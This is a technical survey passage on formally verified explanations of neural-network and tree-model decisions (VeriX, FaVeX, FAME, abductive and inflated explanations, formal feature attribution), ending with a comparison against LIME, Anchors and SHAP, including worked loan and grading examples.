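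A network that is harder to fool with small changes also has shorter explanations, because fewer pixels must be fixed to guarantee its decision. Wu and colleagues retrained the fully connected MNIST network on adversarial examples, which lowered its accuracy from 93.8% to 92.9%. Among correctly classified digits, the share with an empty explanation rose from 4% to 52%, and the explanations of the rest shrank from 177 pixels to 128.

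Explanation size also helps identify errors. For the original network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct decisions and 399 for wrong ones. Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to spot mistakes from explanation size and the network's confidence. In samples where half the decisions were wrong, it correctly judged whether the network was right for about 82% of MNIST images and 73% of traffic signs. This is useful because users cannot tell from a test-set accuracy of 94% which decisions to doubt, but producing the explanations takes a lot of computation. Confidence alone spotted mistakes about as well as explanation size alone, and it requires no extra computation. Size was better than confidence at detecting photographs of objects and traffic signs given to a digit classifier.

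### FaVeX

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) starts from the fact that successive queries are nearly identical. Modern verifiers use branch and bound. They calculate bounds on the network's scores, and if these are too loose to settle the query, they pick a ReLU unit and split the problem into two cases, depending on whether the unit's sum is positive or negative. Each case gives tighter bounds, and the verifier keeps splitting until it settles every case or runs out of time.

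The FaVeX algorithm starts each query with the splits saved from the previous one. It also saves the input that came closest to changing the decision. When it frees another pixel, it first varies only that pixel in the saved input, which often produces a counterexample almost immediately. It tests pixels in batches until one fails a test by itself, then tests them one at a time, because long runs of irrelevant pixels are rare after that point.

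FaVeX took 30 seconds on average to explain a traffic sign classification on a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. With the same verifier, batch testing as in VeriX+ took 477 seconds and one-at-a-time testing took 688. The explanations kept 287 of the 1,024 pixels at a distance of 10%. For MNIST at a distance of 20%, they kept 83 pixels and took 48 seconds. All of these explanations are sufficient, and those for which no query reached the time limit are exactly minimal.

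De Palma and colleagues then moved to far larger networks. The largest, CNN-7, has seven layers, about 230,000 ReLU units and 17.2 million trainable parameters. Its developers had trained it to be easy to verify. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the usual method took four hours per MNIST image and seven hours per CIFAR-10 image, and found no counterexamples. It kept 452 and 731 pixels respectively, all because the verifier ran out of time.

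In response, they changed the definition. Their "verifier-optimal" explanation sorts the features into three groups:

- invariants, which the verifier has proved can vary
- counterfactuals, for which it has found an input that changes the decision
- unknowns, for which it ran out of time

The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns. The unknowns also stay free while FaVeX tests later features, so the verifier has a larger region to search and counterexamples are easier to find. On CNN-7, the explanations were about the same length as before, but the algorithm identified an average of 207 counterfactual pixels per MNIST image and 467 per CIFAR-10 image. The average times fell to 74 minutes for MNIST and 109 minutes for CIFAR-10. These averages come from only three images per dataset.

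The result is sufficient but not exactly minimal, and it can include a "counterfactual" feature that isn't needed. In a nine-feature medical example from the paper, the usual method proved that feature 8 could vary and returned features 6, 7 and 9. The new method left feature 7 free as an unknown, found a counterexample when it also freed feature 8, and returned features 6, 7, 8 and 9. Feature 8 therefore counts as a counterfactual, one of the features that De Palma and colleagues consider more important, even though fixing the other three is enough.

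### FAME

All the systems so far test features in an order, and a poor order gives a long explanation. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) points out that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Its method frees many features at once without a fixed order.

Features that can each be freed safely on their own cannot always be freed together, so testing them one at a time is not enough. In the loan example, the applicant would still be approved after losing either the good history or the collateral, but would be refused after losing both. FAME therefore has to limit the combined effect of freeing a group of features. It does this with abstract interpretation, which calculates limits on a program's output over a whole range of inputs without running each one. The interval arithmetic described earlier is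 a simple form. FAME uses a tighter form that puts a linear upper limit on each rival class's lead over the predicted class. Because this limit is a sum over the features, it gives the most that each feature could contribute.

Let $b_i$ be the limit on rival $i$'s lead while every feature is fixed, and $c_{ij}$ the most that freeing feature $j$ could add to it. All the features in a set $A$ can safely vary together if, for every rival $i$,

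$$b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \leq 0$$

Each rival therefore has a budget of $-b_i$, and each free feature uses up part of it. Freeing as many features as possible is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs as many items as they can without exceeding a weight limit. FAME uses a greedy shortcut that repeatedly picks the feature whose largest share of any budget is smallest. In this example from the paper, the budgets are 10 and 20:

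| Feature | Cost for rival 1 | Cost for rival 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| B | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME frees C and then A, which uses 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing B as well would raise the amount used from the first budget to 12, so B stays fixed.

When many features can vary, the limits are loose and may leave no budget. FAME therefore calculates them for inputs that differ from the instance in only a few features, frees a batch of features, and recalculates. It stops when the limits do not allow it to free even one more feature. The resulting explanation is sufficient, but it is minimal only relative to these limits, and a more exact verifier might free more features.

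To bound the gap, FAME frees each remaining feature in turn, along with those already free, and runs a fast search for adversarial examples. If the search finds one, the feature has to stay in the explanation. Only the features for which the search fails could be unnecessary, so the explanation can shrink by at most that number. VeriX+ can then test these features with Marabou to reach an exactly minimal explanation, if Marabou solves every query. The table shows average results for four of the networks from the VeriX+ experiments.

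| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME's limits only | Possibly unnecessary | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 44 | 224 features, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 104 | 114 features, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 12 | 333 features, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 220 | 322 features, 138 s |

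The bound is very cautious. For the convolutional traffic sign network, it allowed for as many as 220 unnecessary features, but the exact check removed none. The largest reduction on any network was about nine features. This suggests that the quick explanation is usually close to minimal on small networks, although the quick method can prove only the weaker bound.

Boumazouza and colleagues describe FAME's explanations as consistently smaller than those of VeriX+, but one of the four was larger. The improvement on MNIST is also doubtful. The VeriX+ paper reports that, at the same distance, its explanations kept 180 pixels, not 280, for the fully connected MNIST network and 101, not 160, for the convolutional one. FAME's explanations are larger than these, but its gain in speed is clearer.

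They also explained ResNet-2B, a deeper network trained on CIFAR-10, for which exact methods ran out of time or memory. At a distance of 2/255, a single round freed only five or six of the 1,024 pixels, but repeated rounds freed 476, in about 32 minutes per image. For the full procedure, the paper reports 241 free pixels. This drop is odd because the final step can only free more pixels, and the paper doesn't explain it. By either count, more than half the image stayed in the explanation.

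### Which mistakes to rule out

A distance-restricted explanation has to rule out every other class, although some mistakes are much worse than others. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) give the example of a stop sign in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*. The network could most easily confuse the sign with "no passing", which is fairly harmless, but confusing it with a 60 km/h limit could be fatal. They argue that the class that is easiest to confuse with the correct one shapes a VeriX explanation, so the explanation reveals little about the dangerous class.

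ViTaX lets the user name the dangerous class. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards that class, then finds the largest set of top-ranked pixels that can vary within the allowed distance without making the network prefer that class. This gives an "even if" statement, for example: even if these sensitive pixels change within that distance, the network will not prefer "60 km/h" to "stop".

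VeriX's proof already rules out the 60 km/h sign along with all the others, so the objection is about the explanation's length and focus. ViTaX also keeps the remaining pixels fixed, which makes its guarantee narrower. A targeted explanation of the usual kind could keep VeriX's definition and have the verifier check only the one dangerous class.

### How far this is from commercial models

CNN-7 is the largest network in these studies. De Palma and colleagues need more than an hour to explain its decision on one small image, and the explanation is sufficient but not minimal. They say that earlier methods for finding exactly minimal explanations scale to networks with 20 to 60 ReLU units, and they describe even their own largest networks as small compared with those in many real-world applications.

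Parameter counts understate the gap. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier since 2015, has about 25 million parameters, not many more than CNN-7. But the difficulty of verification depends mainly on the number of units that can switch between on and off, and ResNet-50 has roughly 10 million of these, about 40 times as many as CNN-7. It usually takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph, and each pixel may need its own query. Most commercial networks have also not been trained to be easy to verify, and language models, with billions of parameters, are even further from being verifiable.

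A network that scores loan applications can be much smaller. If it has one hidden layer of 20 units and a couple of dozen input features, a MILP solver can usually explain a decision in about a second without a distance limit.

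## Making explanations short, realistic and informative

An explanation that a solver has proved correct can still be hard for the applicant to use. It may list dozens of features, including some needed only to rule out people who could not exist. It may give exact values but not how far they could move without changing the decision, and it may be one of 30 equally correct explanations. Researchers have proposed a remedy for each problem, but each remedy has a drawback.

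### Accepting some exceptions

An explanation can be shorter if we allow its precision to fall below 1. The table shows the precision of several possible explanations for approving the applicant with all four advantages, assuming all 16 possible applicants are equally likely.

| Facts in the explanation | Applicants who match | Approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 5 | 5/16 |
| income | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
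| income, collateral | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| income, history | 4 | 4 | 1 |

A lender satisfied with a precision of 60% could give income as the whole explanation. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) study this trade-off between precision and size in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* because they consider size the most visible drawback of logical explanations. Like the reasons that the bank gave the two friends, {income} fits refusals as well as approvals, since the lender refuses three of the eight applicants who have an income. With an exact method, the lender at least knows this proportion exactly.

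Allowing precision below 100% also makes the computation harder. A guarantee only requires showing that no counterexample exists, but to establish a precision of 95%, a program has to count the counterexamples. Counting is easy for a decision tree, because each path covers a known share of the inputs. For example, among applicants with an income, half are approved through a good history and another eighth through collateral and low debt, so 5/8 are approved in total. For classifiers written as general logic circuits, Izza and colleagues think the exact problem is almost certainly beyond today's solvers.

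Finding a minimal set is also harder. Freeing a feature can raise precision, as with the earlier refused applicant with a good history, so deletion may stop too early. Suppose a shop's model accepts an order if the card and delivery address are both domestic or both foreign, and each can be domestic or from one of two foreign countries. The model accepts five of the nine possible orders. For a customer whose card and address are both domestic, fixing both gives a precision of 1. Freeing only one lowers it to 1/3, but freeing both gives 5/9. If the required precision is 50%, deletion keeps both facts although neither is needed.

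To be sure that a set of features is minimal, a program may therefore have to try removing every combination of them. Izza and colleagues instead look for "locally-minimal" sets, from which no single feature can be removed. They show how to find one for a decision tree in polynomial time, and most of the sets in their experiments were also subset-minimal. For neural networks and tree ensembles, Bassan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can keep an explanation of a single decision within a bounded factor of the smallest size, unless SAT can be solved in polynomial time.

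Precision also depends on which inputs are counted and how often each occurs. The figure of 3/4 for {income, collateral} assumes that good history and low debt each occur half the time. If 60% of the applicants who match have a good history and 90% have low debt, independently of each other, the precision for the same model is 96%. If the shares are 20% and 30%, it is 44%.

Real features are rarely independent, so a developer might prefer to measure precision on past records. This works for short explanations that match many people. But a list of 15 facts may match only the applicant's own record, in which case its precision on the data is 100% whatever the model predicts for everyone else. An abductive explanation has no counterexamples, so the developer doesn't have to choose how to estimate how common each input is.

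### Leaving out impossible inputs

An explanation that covers every input must also account for inputs that never occur. In the loan example, {income, collateral} fails only because of applicants with collateral, high debt and a poor credit history. Suppose that collateral always comes with low debt, perhaps because the bank accepts collateral only from people who owe little. Then no such applicants exist, and income and collateral guarantee approval.

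A developer can give the solver this knowledge as an extra constraint. If $\varphi(x)$ means that input $x$ satisfies the background constraints, a set $X$ is sufficient when

$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \big(\varphi(x) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)\big)$$

The approved applicant's explanations become {income, history} and {income, collateral}. The contrastive explanation {history, low debt} disappears because no applicant can have collateral without low debt.

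Low debt no longer appears in any explanation, so by definition it has become irrelevant, although the model still uses it. The same could happen to a sensitive feature such as age. Suppose a model refuses applicants who are both retired and over 60, and the constraints include the rule that all retired people are over 60. Retirement alone then explains the refusal, and age is irrelevant. Anyone who claims that a feature is irrelevant therefore has to state which constraints they assume.

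Some constraints come from the bank's own procedures, but nobody is likely to write down all the others. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) extracts them from the training data. The program removes the decision column and treats each remaining feature in turn as the target. A MaxSAT solver then lists short rules that have no exceptions in the data. For example, census records yield the rule that anyone listed as a husband is married. With rules limited to five conditions, the program found about 2,000 per dataset on average, taking less than 30 seconds on 59 of 62 datasets.

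The rules made abductive explanations shorter and contrastive ones longer. The table gives the average size of the smallest explanations for boosted trees.

| Dataset | Abductive: no rules | Abductive: with rules | Contrastive: no rules | Contrastive: with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| compas (reoffending) | 3.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| lending (loans) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
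| recidivism (reoffending) | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Contrastive explanations get longer because many of the single changes that would flip a decision are impossible. The longer explanations are probably more useful, since they describe changes that someone could make. Across all the datasets, the time to compute an abductive explanation for a boosted tree stayed at about 80 milliseconds with the rules, while the time for a contrastive explanation rose from 97 to 151 milliseconds.

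### When a rule is false

A rule with no exceptions in the training data may still be false. Yu and colleagues tested their rules on data the program had not seen, and the rules held about 99% of the time on average.

One of their examples shows how a false rule can remove a necessary feature from an explanation. A small model predicts a high income for anyone who is married. For everyone else, it predicts a low income if the person is a man who is not listed as a husband. For a separated man who lives outside a family, it predicts a low income, and the abductive explanation is his marital status, his sex and his place in the household. In a sample of six people, every man living outside a family is separated. Treating that pattern as a rule removes marital status from the explanation, leaving only his sex and his place in the household.

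The rule is clearly false in the real world. A man who never married and lives alone breaks it, but he doesn't make the shorter explanation wrong, because the model predicts a low income for him too. A married man who lives apart from his wife also breaks the rule, and the shorter explanation is wrong about him because it covers him but the model predicts a high income. So a false rule makes an explanation false only if someone who breaks the rule also matches the explanation and gets a different decision.

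Another problem arises when the person asking for an explanation breaks a rule. Suppose the constraints rule out applicants with both collateral and high debt, but such a person applies. The solver will find no counterexample to any claim about them, so {collateral, high debt} would "guarantee" both an approval and a refusal. Yu and colleagues' proofs assume that the instance obeys every rule, which is a strong assumption for mined rules. If each of 2,000 rules failed for 1% of people, the average person would break 20 of them. A program should discard the rules a person breaks before explaining that person's decision.

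Yu and colleagues also provide a way to check the rules an explanation depends on. After finding an explanation, their program removes the rules one at a time, tests whether the explanation still holds, and keeps only the rules it needs. These are few enough for a loan officer to read. The lender's letter could then say, "Your income and collateral were enough, given that we accept collateral only from people with low debt."

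### Ranges instead of single values

An abductive explanation fixes each of its features at one value. Labbaf and colleagues complained that this gives little information when the feature is a number. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) keeps the same features but widens each value to the largest range, or the largest set of categories, that still guarantees the decision.

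Their example is a model that grades students on four marks from 0 to 10. The final score is the larger of the project mark and a weighted average of the quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%). A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. One student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project, which gives a score of 8. The quiz and project marks form an abductive explanation of the B. The project mark keeps the score from falling below 8, and the quiz mark limits the average to 8.5, even with full marks for the exam and homework.

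The program then widens the range of quiz marks in steps of 0.2. The quiz mark can fall to 0, because the project mark alone guarantees at least a B. It can rise to 6.6, but at 6.8 a student with full marks for the exam and homework would get an A. The project mark can then vary from 7 to 8.8. The inflated explanation is that any student with a quiz mark of at most 6.6 and a project mark between 7 and 8.8 gets a B. This covers many more students than "5 in the quiz and 8 in the project", and it shows how close the student was to another grade.

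The ranges can depend on the order in which the program widens them. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least €60,000, and an applicant has an income of €50,000 and savings of €30,000. If the program widens income first, the explanation is an income of at least €30,000 and savings of at least €30,000. If it widens savings first, the explanation is an income of at least €50,000 and savings of at least €10,000. Both are correct, but neither shows that the lender adds the two amounts. Labbaf and colleagues' formulas can express such a relation, but they use many more inequalities.

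Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests of 100 trees, trained on 38 datasets. A forest compares each numerical feature with a limited set of thresholds, so the program can test whole intervals between thresholds instead of small steps. An explanation took 7.1 seconds on average, but less than three seconds on 26 datasets. Explanations took much longer for models with many thresholds. On one dataset of breast cancer cases, the time rose from 0.8 seconds for a plain explanation to 144 seconds for an inflated one. On three datasets the program could not widen anything. It would not be able to widen anything in the loan example either, because a yes/no feature that can take both values is no longer part of the explanation.

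### Guaranteeing the model's confidence

An abductive explanation guarantees the decision, but the model may be less confident in other cases the explanation covers, as the admissions example showed. In the earlier boosted-tree example, the 35-year-old with a permanent job scored 2.5, and age and job guaranteed a score of at least 0.5. A standard formula, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns a score $s$ into a confidence. The model is 92% confident about this person, but the explanation also covers people about whom the model is only 62% confident.

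Chagas and colleagues define an explanation's minimum confidence threshold as the lowest confidence the model can have in its prediction when the explanation's features are fixed. A solver finds it by minimising the total score with those features fixed. A user can require a higher threshold, in which case the deletion algorithm frees a feature only if the lowest possible score stays above the score corresponding to that threshold. For a guarantee of 90%, the score must stay above about 2.2, so the explanation of the example has to include income as well. The threshold cannot exceed the model's confidence in its prediction for the instance being explained, because that instance matches its own explanation.

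This guarantee is easier to work with than precision. Freeing a feature can never raise the minimum score, so one pass of deletion still produces a subset-minimal explanation.

The table shows average results for positive predictions on four datasets. The stricter explanations had to keep at least 75% of the instance's score.

| Dataset | Model's confidence | Plain: guaranteed | Plain: features | Stricter: guaranteed | Stricter: features |
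|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (telescope signals) | 84% | 59% | 3.5 | 81% | 5.3 |
| Adult (income) | 87% | 58% | 4.9 | 84% | 6.7 |
| Mushroom | 99% | 62% | 3.3 | 99% | 8.0 |
| Spambase (email) | 92% | 52% | 13.3 | 89% | 19.1 |

For Spambase, the plain explanations guarantee little better than chance. Chagas and colleagues call the increase in length modest because six extra features are only about 10% of the dataset's 57. But a reader gets a Spambase explanation that is 44% longer and a Mushroom explanation that is more than twice as long.

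Explanations can sometimes be improved without making them longer. When Chagas and colleagues looked for any explanation with a better guarantee than the original, they found one of the same size in between 1% and 34% of cases, depending on the dataset and class. Two explanations of equal length can therefore differ a good deal in how much confidence they guarantee, and a program that stops at the first one it finds does not check whether another of the same length guarantees more.

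### Choosing among many explanations

Related features can multiply the number of correct explanations. Suppose an explanation contains ten measurements, and the data record each one in both metric and imperial units. Choosing either version of each measurement gives 1,024 equivalent explanations. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring constraints between features can cause this kind of rapid growth. They propose comparing the explanations' coverage, the set of instances that each one explains, and discarding redundant explanations.

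Explanations that differ in substance remain, and someone has to choose among them. Iser draws on research in the social sciences to propose several criteria:

- a contrast case, the particular alternative that the person has in mind
- generality, which favours the explanation that covers the most data points
- anomaly, which favours the one that covers the fewest
- minimality, which favours the shortest

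How much explanation the student's B needs depends on which grade it is contrasted with. The project mark of 8 is enough to explain why the grade was not a C, because it rules out anything below a B. Explaining why the grade was not an A also requires the quiz mark. An explanation that answers both questions is therefore longer than necessary for someone who only wants to know why the grade was not a C.

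The other criteria can conflict. In the loan example, {income, history} covers four of the 16 possible applicants and {income, collateral, low debt} covers two, so the first is better on generality and minimality, but the second is better on anomaly. In a country where few people have a credit history, the second might cover more of the bank's actual customers, which would make it more general despite its length. Iser suggests writing such preferences as objectives for a MaxSAT solver, which can handle several at once. The suggestion comes from a position paper without experiments, and the user still has to decide which preference comes first.

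The choice of explanation also gives the lender some power. If one explanation of a refusal mentions the applicant's postcode and another does not, the lender can send the second without lying. If the lender committed in advance to a rule for choosing, this would be harder, but the applicant would still see only one explanation.

### Counting how often each feature appears

Another option is to summarise all the explanations instead of choosing one. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) gives each feature a number, as SHAP does, but defines it as the share of abductive explanations that contain the feature:

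$$\text{ffa}(i) = \frac{\text{number of abductive explanations that contain } i}{\text{number of abductive explanations}}$$

For the approved applicant, income scores 1 because it is in both explanations. History, collateral and low debt each score 1/2. A necessary feature always scores 1, and an irrelevant one always scores 0. A postcode that contributed to the refusal would score above 0, so no selection rule could hide it.

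History, collateral and low debt all score 1/2, even though one explanation combines history with income alone and the other combines collateral with both income and low debt. A weighted version accounts for this difference by dividing each explanation's vote equally among its features, so income scores 5/12, history 1/4, and collateral and low debt 1/6 each. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) points out that the two versions match the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices, which researchers use to measure the power of parties in a coalition. An abductive explanation corresponds to a coalition that wins but would lose if any one member left.

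*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) calls formal feature attribution an "unbiased" measure of influence. It is unbiased in that it gives every explanation equal weight, but this makes it sensitive to how the data are recorded. Suppose the lender gets debt figures from two agencies that always agree, and the model accepts a low figure from either. The approval now has three explanations, because {income, collateral, low debt} appears once for each agency's figure. History's score falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and collateral's rises to 2/3, although the lender makes the same decisions. Removing redundant explanations first, as Cooper and Amgoud propose, should prevent this.

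Exact scores also require the complete list of explanations, which can take exponentially long to compute. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) estimates the scores before the list is complete, but early estimates can be far off. In the earlier run of MARCO, the first abductive explanation was {income, collateral, low debt}, so history would have scored 0 and collateral 1. The scores became correct in the third round, when the program found {income, history}.

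Even exact scores do not show which combinations of facts are enough for a decision. A different lender might approve anyone with income and collateral, or with income, a good history and low debt. An applicant with all four advantages would get the same scores from both lenders, 1 for income and 1/2 for each of the others. But the first lender would approve someone with only an income and a good history, while the second would refuse them.

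## Testing popular explanation tools against exact answers

LIME, Anchors and SHAP are far more widely used than any logical explainer. The paper that introduced SHAP had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. All three tools need only the model's outputs, so they work on models that no solver can handle. When a model is small enough to encode for a solver, researchers can compare the tools' explanations with exact ones.

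### How the three tools work

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model near the instance with a simpler one. It makes many altered copies of the instance, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results, with closer copies counting for more. The coefficients of this sum are the explanation. If LIME sampled all 16 possible loan applicants and counted them equally, the coefficients would be 5/8 for income, 3/8 for history, and 1/8 each for collateral and low debt. This ranking is sensible, but it does not by itself show that income and history together guarantee approval.

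Anchors, by the same three researchers (2018), searches for a rule such as "if the applicant has an income and a good history, approve". It adds conditions and samples matching inputs until the rule's estimated precision reaches a target such as 95%. The resulting rule looks like an abductive explanation, but it has been checked only on a sample. If a rule has one exception per thousand matching inputs, a sample of 100 will contain no exceptions about 90% of the time.

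SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for the instance and its average output. Each feature's share is the average amount by which its value moves the expected output. Since an exact calculation can involve every subset of the features, the software usually samples subsets and fills in the missing features from a background dataset. For the applicant with all four advantages, the exact scores are 0.43 for income, 0.14 for history, and 0.06 each for collateral and low debt. These scores and the average approval rate of 0.31 add up to 1, the model's output for approval.

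### The 2019 audits

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, checked explanations from Anchors. They wrote a trained model and an Anchors rule as one logical formula. They then estimated how many inputs support the rule using an approximate model counter, a program that estimates how many solutions a formula has. In the loan example, this method would give a rule with only income and collateral a precision of 75%.

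This is a fair test of Anchors because it measures the same quantity that the tool estimates. However, plain counting treats all inputs as equally likely, while Anchors samples inputs that resemble the data. As in the earlier loan example, precision depends heavily on how common each kind of applicant is. A low count may therefore result from unrealistic inputs rather than poor sampling.

In the same year, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva used an SMT solver to check heuristic explanations of boosted trees. They tested whether the features in each explanation were sufficient for the decision, so a single counterexample was enough to fail an explanation. This standard is stricter than the tools are designed to meet. Anchors allows some exceptions. LIME and SHAP only score features, so an auditor has to use the scores to choose a set of features to test.

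Marques-Silva concludes from this line of work that tools that treat the model as a black box produce unsound explanations, often far from any sound one. This matters most for Anchors, because its explanations are if-then rules, which readers can easily mistake for guarantees. For SHAP, the larger dispute is whether the scores would be misleading even if computed exactly.

### A SHAP score worked out by hand

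Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output over all inputs that agree with the instance on the features in $S$. With $m$ features, the SHAP score of feature $i$ is

$$\text{SHAP}(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Suppose we reveal the instance's features one at a time in a random order. The fraction is the probability that the features in $S$ come before feature $i$ and all the others come after it. The SHAP score is therefore the average change in $v$ when we reveal feature $i$.

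Marques-Silva's example is a regression tree, a decision tree that outputs a number. Features 1 and 2 can be 0 or 1, and feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2. The tree has four possible outputs:

- 1/2 if feature 1 is 1
- 0 if feature 1 is 0 and feature 3 is 0 or 2
- 9/2 if feature 1 is 0, feature 3 is 1 and feature 2 is 0
- 9/4 if feature 1 is 0, feature 3 is 1 and feature 2 is 1

The instance is (1, 1, 2), for which the output is 1/2. With all 12 possible inputs equally likely, the averages are:

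| Features fixed | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 13/16 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 5/8 |
| 3 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/4 |
| all three | 1/2 |

The features can be revealed in six orders. In the order 2, 3, 1, for example, the average goes from 13/16 to 5/8, then to 1/4, then to 1/2. The table shows how much each feature changes the average.

| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
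|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −5/16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | −5/16 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | −2/16 | −3/16 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | +4/16 | −3/16 | −6/16 |
| 3, 1, 2 | +4/16 | 0 | −9/16 |
| 3, 2, 1 | +4/16 | 0 | −9/16 |
| **SHAP score** | **0** | **−0.0625** | **−0.25** |

When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1/2 regardless of the other two features. Changing feature 1 to 0 changes the output, so {1} is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one. Yet feature 1 gets a score of 0, while the two irrelevant features get nonzero scores.

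This analysis counts any difference in the output as a change. Marques-Silva's paper sets a tolerance of 1/2, which does not fit the example. Under that tolerance, an output of 0 would count as equal to 1/2, so fixing feature 3 at 2 would also be sufficient, and feature 3 would be relevant.

### Whether the score is wrong

A defender of SHAP can reply that feature 1's score of 0 is the right answer to a different question, which is how much each feature moves the output away from its average. The three scores add up to −5/16, which is the output for this instance, 1/2, minus the average output, 13/16. The average is high because of the two large outputs, 9/2 and 9/4. Learning that feature 3 is 2 rules out both, so feature 3 accounts for much of the decrease. Learning the value of feature 1 lowers the average if it comes before feature 3 and raises it if it comes afterwards, and these effects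 happen to cancel out.

The reply is correct, but it means that a score of 0 does not show that a feature had no influence. Early advocates of these scores encouraged people to read 0 that way. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a July 2026 talk by Marques-Silva (2026), quotes a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which states that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" is assigned a contribution of 0. The mathematical guarantee covers only features that never change the average, whichever other features are already known. Features 2 and 3 do change it, because they matter when feature 1 is 0.

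The scores also depend on outputs that this instance could never receive while feature 1 stays the same. The talk compares two decision trees that both output 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. The trees differ only in two outputs for other inputs, which are 4 and 7 in the first tree and 2 and 3 in the second. For the same instance, the scores are 0, 0.083 and −0.5 in the first tree and 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222 in the second. If the outputs are only class labels, renumbering the classes changes the explanation. Users can avoid that particular problem by explaining the model's probability for one class instead of the label it predicts.

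Measuring contributions from a reference input instead of the average does not solve the problem either. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a model with two yes/no features that outputs 1 if feature 1 is 1, and otherwise twice the value of feature 2. For the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores 1, although feature 1 alone fixes the output.

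The critics designed these cases to make SHAP fail, so the examples don't show how often it misleads people. Marques-Silva's talk offers broader evidence from all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features. It gives the share of functions in which each problem occurs for at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs, so the counts also set limits on the share of individual decisions affected.

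| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Decisions affected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The worst problem is rare among these functions, though few of them resemble a trained model. The most common problem can be fairly harmless. For example, when the lender approves an applicant whose only advantages are an income and a good history, collateral and debt are irrelevant, yet each has a SHAP score of −0.03, compared with 0.39 for income and 0.35 for history. The small negative scores are reasonable, because having no collateral lowers an applicant's chances when the lender's view of their history is unknown. But a lender could not use SHAP to show that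 age played no part in a refusal, because a relevant feature can have a score of exactly 0.

SHAP's defenders also cite its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its contribution to discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), who quote this defence in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, reply that popularity cannot establish rigour and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions based on SHAP. Citations are weak evidence, but a discovery that later experiments confirmed is better evidence. Such a discovery supports using SHAP to decide what to investigate next, but it is little help to a refused applicant, who has no later experiment to check the scores against.

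### Changing the game

The critics have narrowed their complaint over time. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argued that Shapley values themselves could give misleading measures of a feature's importance. Létoffé and colleagues now blame the quantity that SHAP divides among the features, which is the average output. Shapley's method can divide any quantity, and they propose using one based on whether the decision stays the same.

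The milder version sets the payout to the precision of the fixed features. In the regression tree, fixing feature 1 raises the precision from 1/2 to 1, and fixing the others has no effect, so the scores become 1/2, 0 and 0. The stricter version sets the payout to 1 if the fixed features are sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise, which gives scores of 1, 0 and 0.

For the loan applicant with all four advantages, the stricter score is the share of the 24 possible orders in which a feature completes a sufficient set. Income does so in 14 orders, history in six, and collateral and low debt in two each, so their scores are 7/12, 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12. This ranking matches SHAP's, whereas formal feature attribution gives history, collateral and low debt equal scores. In 1954, Shapley and Shubik used the same calculation to measure the power of committee members, counting how often each member's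 vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

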